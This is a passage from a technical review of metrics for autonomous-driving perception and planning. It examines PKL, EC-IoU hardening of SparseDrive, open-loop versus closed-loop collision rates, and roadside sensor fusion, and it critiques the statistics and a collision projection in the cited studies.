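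*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) found that PKL broadly agrees with mAP but depends much more on the driving situation. The detector MEGVII had a PKL of 0.13 when the ego vehicle was stationary and 1.35 when it was moving slowly, although its mAP was almost the same (0.49 and 0.51). The paper also notes that the planner has no route, so it can't determine whether to turn left or right at a junction.

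PKL can also be low when detection errors came close to changing the planner's decision. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) gives an example in which phantoms greatly changed the planner's internal costs but hardly changed the resulting path. In a slightly different scene, the same phantoms might have changed the path as well.

The planner's limited precision also makes PKL less useful for evaluating hardening. The position it predicted as most likely was on average 1.27 m from where the human driver went, and the 0.3 m grid can hide small shifts in a box. PKL is therefore better suited to evaluating missed or phantom objects than an extra 20 cm of box coverage.

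### Filtering detections by criticality

In *Object criticality for safer navigation*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) used PKL to test whether their criticality scores could improve planning as well as evaluation. They took the boxes that two detectors, REG and FCOS3D, predicted on ten nuScenes scenes and changed only which boxes reached the planner. In one trial they discarded boxes with low criticality. In another they kept every highly critical box, even if its confidence was below the usual threshold. The table shows the results for REG; lower values are better.

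| Boxes passed to the planner | Mean PKL | Median PKL |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.55 | 79.0 | 22.7 |
| Same, without boxes of low criticality | 43.8 | 9.0 |
| Same, plus all boxes with criticality above 0.95 | 81.4 | 27.3 |

Discarding unimportant boxes nearly halved the mean PKL for REG but only lowered it from 4.10 to 4.08 for FCOS3D. Ceccarelli and Montecchi chose the best criticality threshold on the same ten scenes they used for the results. A threshold of zero discards nothing, so the best threshold cannot do worse than no filter, and some improvement was almost certain. REG's values are also far above the 0.65 to 1.79 that the 2020 analysis lists for three other detectors. Ceccarelli and Montecchi point out that PKL depends on sizes, headings and speeds, which average precision largely ignores, so filtering may have helped mainly by removing boxes with bad values for these.

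The second trial is closer to hardening because it can recover missed objects. It made PKL slightly worse, since many of the recovered boxes were phantoms. But in one scene it recovered a bus that the usual threshold had removed, and the planned path moved closer to the one based on the true boxes. The average PKL can't show whether a few such recoveries are worth the extra phantoms. Ceccarelli and Montecchi therefore suggest checking whether the most likely path overlaps any real vehicle within four seconds, but they had not yet done so.

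### Adding EC-IoU to SparseDrive

The most direct attempt to connect hardening with collisions uses SparseDrive, a network that produces a driving path from camera images (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024). SparseDrive detects and tracks objects, predicts their motion and proposes several paths for the ego vehicle. It then sets a path's score to zero if the vehicle would hit an object moving as predicted, and picks the path with the highest score.

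In their 2026 paper, Liao and colleagues added the EC-IoU loss to SparseDrive's ordinary box loss and left all other losses unchanged. They trained each version ten times on nuScenes, with ten epochs per run, and reported averages.

| | SparseDrive | With EC-IoU, α = 2 | With EC-IoU, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDS | 52.43% | 51.68% | 51.46% |
| Mean IoU | 43.97% | 43.67% | 43.51% |
| Mean EC-IoU | 42.46% | 43.15% | 43.25% |
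| Tracking accuracy | 36.97% | 36.47% | 36.23% |
| Distance from the human driver's path | 0.59 m | 0.60 m | 0.60 m |
| Collision rate | 0.111% | 0.086% | 0.078% |

The collision rate fell by 22.5% with α = 2 and by 29.7% with α = 4, while detection and tracking scores fell slightly. In one example where another car cut in, the hardened version slowed down earlier and then accelerated more decisively, much like the human driver.

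The final check could plausibly explain the improvement. If the boxes cover the near sides of objects better, the check can reject paths that would have hit those sides. In an earlier experiment by Sun and colleagues, adding this check lowered the collision rate from 0.12% to 0.08%, so it can have an effect of this size. Repeating the hardening experiment with the check switched off would show whether the improvement depends on it.

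The percentages correspond to very few events. Sun and colleagues don't state how many samples they scored, but the nuScenes validation set has 6,019. Li and colleagues count 5,119 of these with a complete three-second future path, which a planning test needs. The table converts the average rates into events per training run.

| Samples scored | SparseDrive | With EC-IoU, α = 2 | With EC-IoU, α = 4 |
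|---|---|---|---|
| 6,019 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| 5,119 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 4.0 |

The 30% reduction is therefore a difference of about two events per run. The number of affected samples could be higher, because the published rate averages the rates for one, two and three seconds ahead. A collision that appears only in the three-second rate adds a third of an event to the average, so two events could represent five or six samples. But samples are half a second apart, so several may come from the same encounter.

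Liao and colleagues trained each version ten times, which is a better design than most hardening experiments use, and both settings improved on the baseline. But they don't report how much the runs varied. If single runs had a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points, the 0.033-point difference between the averages would be about 2.5 standard errors. If the standard deviation were 0.05 points, the difference would be only 1.5 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. More runs would reduce this uncertainty, but they would all still use the same 150 validation scenes.

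Sun and colleagues reported a collision rate of 0.08% for their small, unhardened model, whose NDS of 52.5% matches that of Liao and colleagues' baseline. Liao and colleagues' hardened version therefore only equals the original published result. This doesn't invalidate their comparison, since they trained both versions themselves, but it shows how much the rate can change between training setups. In their paper, Sun and colleagues also list what appears to be the same configuration at 0.08% in one table and 0.07% in another.

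### What the nuScenes collision rate measures

These collisions are all hypothetical because the test is open-loop. A collision is counted if the ego vehicle's planned path overlaps a road user's recorded position. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that such a test can't fully represent a driving system's performance.

A planner can score well on this test without detecting anything. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network that received only the ego vehicle's past motion and a command such as "turn left". It stayed closer to the human driver's path than VAD, a camera-based driving network, and had a collision rate of 0.19%, compared with VAD's 0.14%. Zhai and colleagues calculate that the difference amounts to only two or three of their 4,819 samples.

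Li and colleagues then replaced all of VAD's camera images with blank ones. Its detection score fell from 45.5% to zero, but its collision rate rose only from 0.33% to 0.54%. With simulated rain, detection became much worse, but the collision rate fell slightly. They attribute these results to the data. The ego vehicle drives straight in 73.9% of nuScenes, so if it keeps going as before, it usually does what the human driver did.

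SparseDrive is less open to this criticism. Sun and colleagues have the network estimate the speed from earlier frames instead of giving it the measured value. When Li and colleagues tested a version of VAD that also lacked the measured speed, blank images raised its collision rate from 1.09% to 7.63%. Detection therefore probably matters more to SparseDrive's score than to the standard VAD's, and testing SparseDrive with blank images would show how much.

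The way a program checks for overlaps also affects the collision rate. Older versions drew obstacles on a grid of 0.5 m squares, which made about 2% of the human drivers' paths count as collisions, although none of them hit anything. They also assumed that the ego vehicle never changed its heading. Sun and colleagues fixed both problems by comparing rotated boxes directly. But whether a change appears to make driving safer can still depend on the program. UniAD, another driving network, has an optional step that moves its path away from obstacles. Li and colleagues report that this step lowers UniAD's collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51%, while Sun and colleagues report an increase from 0.25% to 0.61%.

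A planner can also avoid other vehicles by leaving the road. In the test by Li and colleagues, UniAD's optional step increased the share of paths that crossed the road edge from 1.7% to 7.8%. Liao and colleagues don't report this figure for the hardened SparseDrive, but it would be worth checking because nearer or wider boxes could push the planned path outwards. Recorded traffic also can't react. If the hardened vehicle slows down earlier than the human driver did, a car behind may drive through it, which would count as a collision even though a real driver would probably have braked.

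*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop scores, arguing that the problem lies in the choice of test data and metrics, and that quick tests help developers make progress. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this view. It compares published open-loop and closed-loop results for the same driving systems. Distance from the human driver's path did not predict closed-loop performance. However, the combined score of NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark that includes collisions and progress, ranked eight systems in nearly the same order as a closed-loop test, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

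That result doesn't validate the SparseDrive comparison. NAVSIM's collision score alone had a correlation of only 0.45, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to a ceiling effect, since all eight systems avoided collisions in at least 97.8% of cases. On nuScenes, SparseDrive avoids collisions in 99.89% of samples before hardening and 99.92% afterwards, which leaves even less room to distinguish good systems.

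### Closed-loop tests of the same planners

SparseDrive collides far more often when it has to avoid a crash itself than it does on nuScenes recordings. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) describes a closed-loop benchmark that reconstructs nuScenes scenes as realistic images and puts another road user on a collision course. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) found that the unhardened SparseDrive collided in 52.7% of these tests. The nuScenes rate is much lower mainly because the recordings contain hardly any emergencies.

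Many of these collisions don't seem to be caused by detection errors. *NeuroNCAP* reports that UniAD often planned a dangerous path even though it had detected the other vehicle. Adding a step that steers the path away from detected objects lowered UniAD's collision rate from 88.6% to 68.7%.

Theocharous and colleagues improved SparseDrive without changing its detector. They generated 100 dangerous scenes with a suitable evasive path for each, added new path options and retrained only the prediction and planning part. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. The true gain may be smaller, because they picked the training epoch with the best closed-loop performance. Still, the result suggests that hardening the detector may do little for a planner that was never trained to swerve. After similar training, UniAD improved substantially in open-loop tests but only modestly in closed-loop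 tests, so an open-loop gain like the one from EC-IoU may not carry over to closed-loop tests either.

A natural next step would be to run the hardened SparseDrive through NeuroNCAP. If EC-IoU also lowered the collision rate there by 30%, from 52.7% to about 37%, some 160 independent runs per version would give an 80% chance of confirming it. Confirming the fall from 0.111% to 0.078% with the same probability would take about 136,000 independent samples per version. Dangerous scenes are therefore much more informative, but they don't show how often such situations arise on the road.

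Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop benchmark, combines collisions, completed distance and other infractions into one driving score. Wang and colleagues found that SafeDrive, a cautious system with the best collision score of the eight, ranked only fifth on Bench2Drive, and they attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. A hardened detector could also prevent collisions but lower the driving score by making the vehicle drive more slowly. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) showed that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measured how long a vehicle stood still. The two had a correlation of 0.97 across eight models. A phantom that keeps the vehicle stationary could therefore improve its comfort score. A team should report collisions, progress and needless stops separately.

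*SparseDriveV2* (2026), the successor to SparseDrive, reports a driving score of 89.15 and a success rate of 70% on Bench2Drive without EC-IoU training. This could serve as a baseline for a hardened version. Like Bench2Drive, the Prescan runs behind the USC correlations were closed-loop simulations. None of these studies put a hardened detector in a real vehicle.

### Training the detector for the planner

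PKL is one way to get the planner-based training weights suggested earlier. Philion and colleagues removed each object from a scene in turn and recorded how much PKL rose. A team could use those increases as weights in the detector's classification loss.

Using PKL itself as a loss would be harder. The planner's input marks each grid square as occupied or empty, so a small shift in a box often leaves the input unchanged and gives no gradient for training. PKL would also penalise a cautious plan as much as a dangerous one. The weights would be near zero for any object that the planner wrongly ignores, so the detector could learn to miss the objects that the planner already handles badly.

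Another option is to train the whole system together, as SparseDrive already does in its second stage. Sun and colleagues freeze no weights in that stage, so the planning loss can also adjust the layers that detect objects. But this loss rewards matching human drivers, who were mostly driving straight ahead in uneventful traffic, so it provides little information about emergencies. EC-IoU adds a preference for the near side of objects, which the detector might never learn from the planning loss.

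*Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) applies the same idea to prediction. It trains prediction software according to how errors affect the vehicle's control and tests that software in a driving simulator. The simulator test is closer to a test of collisions than PKL is, but it doesn't show that a detector would benefit from such training.

### Help from roadside sensors

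A sensor on the other side of the road can reveal a pedestrian hidden behind a truck, which better training can't do. Liao and colleagues tested this with CoopDet3D on TUMTraf, a dataset from an intersection near Munich. The detector extracts bird's-eye features separately from the vehicle's sensors and the roadside sensors, then combines them by keeping the larger value at each location.

TUMTraf normally scores detections from a roadside camera's viewpoint and accepts an IoU as low as 0.1. Liao and colleagues counted only objects visible from the ego vehicle and required an IoU of 0.7 for cars, 0.5 for bicycles and 0.3 for pedestrians. They then repeated the scoring with EC-IoU in place of IoU. The table gives the resulting mAP.

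| Sensors | Vehicle only, IoU | With roadside, IoU | Vehicle only, EC-IoU | With roadside, EC-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 28.56% | 54.11% | 30.98% | 43.33% |
| Lidar | 56.98% | 67.49% | 55.09% | 55.76% |
| Both | 61.92% | 71.11% | 60.94% | 68.44% |

Roadside sensors improve every score, but with lidar alone the gain almost disappears under EC-IoU, apparently because of the box shift mentioned earlier. In one example, the roadside lidar removed several phantom objects but made the car ahead seem farther away. The version with both cameras and lidar keeps most of its gain under EC-IoU, 7.5 points instead of 9.2, so it would be the safer choice.

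The roadside sensors may pull the boxes away because they see the objects from another direction. If the roadside lidar measures the far side of a car most clearly, the detector could rely mostly on that lidar's features to place the box. These scores also exclude objects that are fully hidden from the ego vehicle, such as the hidden pedestrian. For such objects, even a slightly misplaced box would be much better than none.

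### A projection of collisions at an intersection

Liao and colleagues also estimated how many collisions roadside sensors could prevent. They start with 1.5 collisions per million vehicles entering an intersection. With 20,000 vehicles a day, this gives 10.95 collisions a year. They assume that automated vehicles would halve this to 5.48, and then calculate the effect of better detection as

change in collisions = ρ · (σ_Col / σ_mAP) · change in mAP

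Here ρ is the correlation between detection scores and collisions, and σ_mAP and σ_Col are their standard deviations. The estimate uses −0.8 for ρ, 5 points for σ_mAP and √5.48, or 2.34, for σ_Col. The 7.5-point gain from roadside sensors then prevents 0.8 × 2.34 / 5 × 7.5 = 2.81 collisions a year and leaves 2.67.

The formula gives the slope of a regression line, which describes how collisions and scores vary together across a group of systems. The slope predicts the effect of improving one system only if differences in score cause the differences in collisions. The value of ρ is also an assumption, because nobody measured it at an intersection or with this mAP. It is based on simulated encounters with a pedestrian and on two other scores, mAUSC and NDS-USC.

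The value of σ_Col is a more basic problem. It should be the spread in collision rates between systems with different detectors, but Liao and colleagues use √5.48, the standard deviation of a Poisson count with a mean of 5.48. The number of collisions would vary by that much from year to year, or between intersections, even if the detectors were identical, so this value doesn't measure the benefit of a better detector.

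With the other values fixed, the projected reduction is always 1.2 × √μ, where μ is the expected number of collisions. The result therefore depends on the length of the period, although the same sensors should prevent the same share of collisions in a month as in a year.

| Period | Expected collisions | Projected reduction | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.46 | 0.81 | 178% |
| One year | 5.48 | 2.81 | 51% |
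| Ten years | 54.8 | 8.88 | 16% |

Liao and colleagues write that if automated vehicles alone reduced collisions to 1.44 a year, roadside sensors could in principle eliminate the rest. This projection comes from the same square root. Because 1.2 × √1.44 is exactly 1.44, the formula predicts zero collisions at that point for any intersection, and fewer than zero below it.

One of the paper's alternative scenarios also contains a mistake. If automated vehicles prevent only 30% of collisions, 7.67 remain, and the formula removes 3.32 of them. The paper reports 3.32 as the number left and a reduction of 56.7%. The correct values are 4.34 left, allowing for rounding, and a reduction of 43%.

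Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the projection rests on strong assumptions and call for closed-loop simulations and long-term field studies. A simulation of the intersection could run the same traffic with and without roadside data and count the collisions, so it would not need an assumed correlation or a substitute for the spread between systems.
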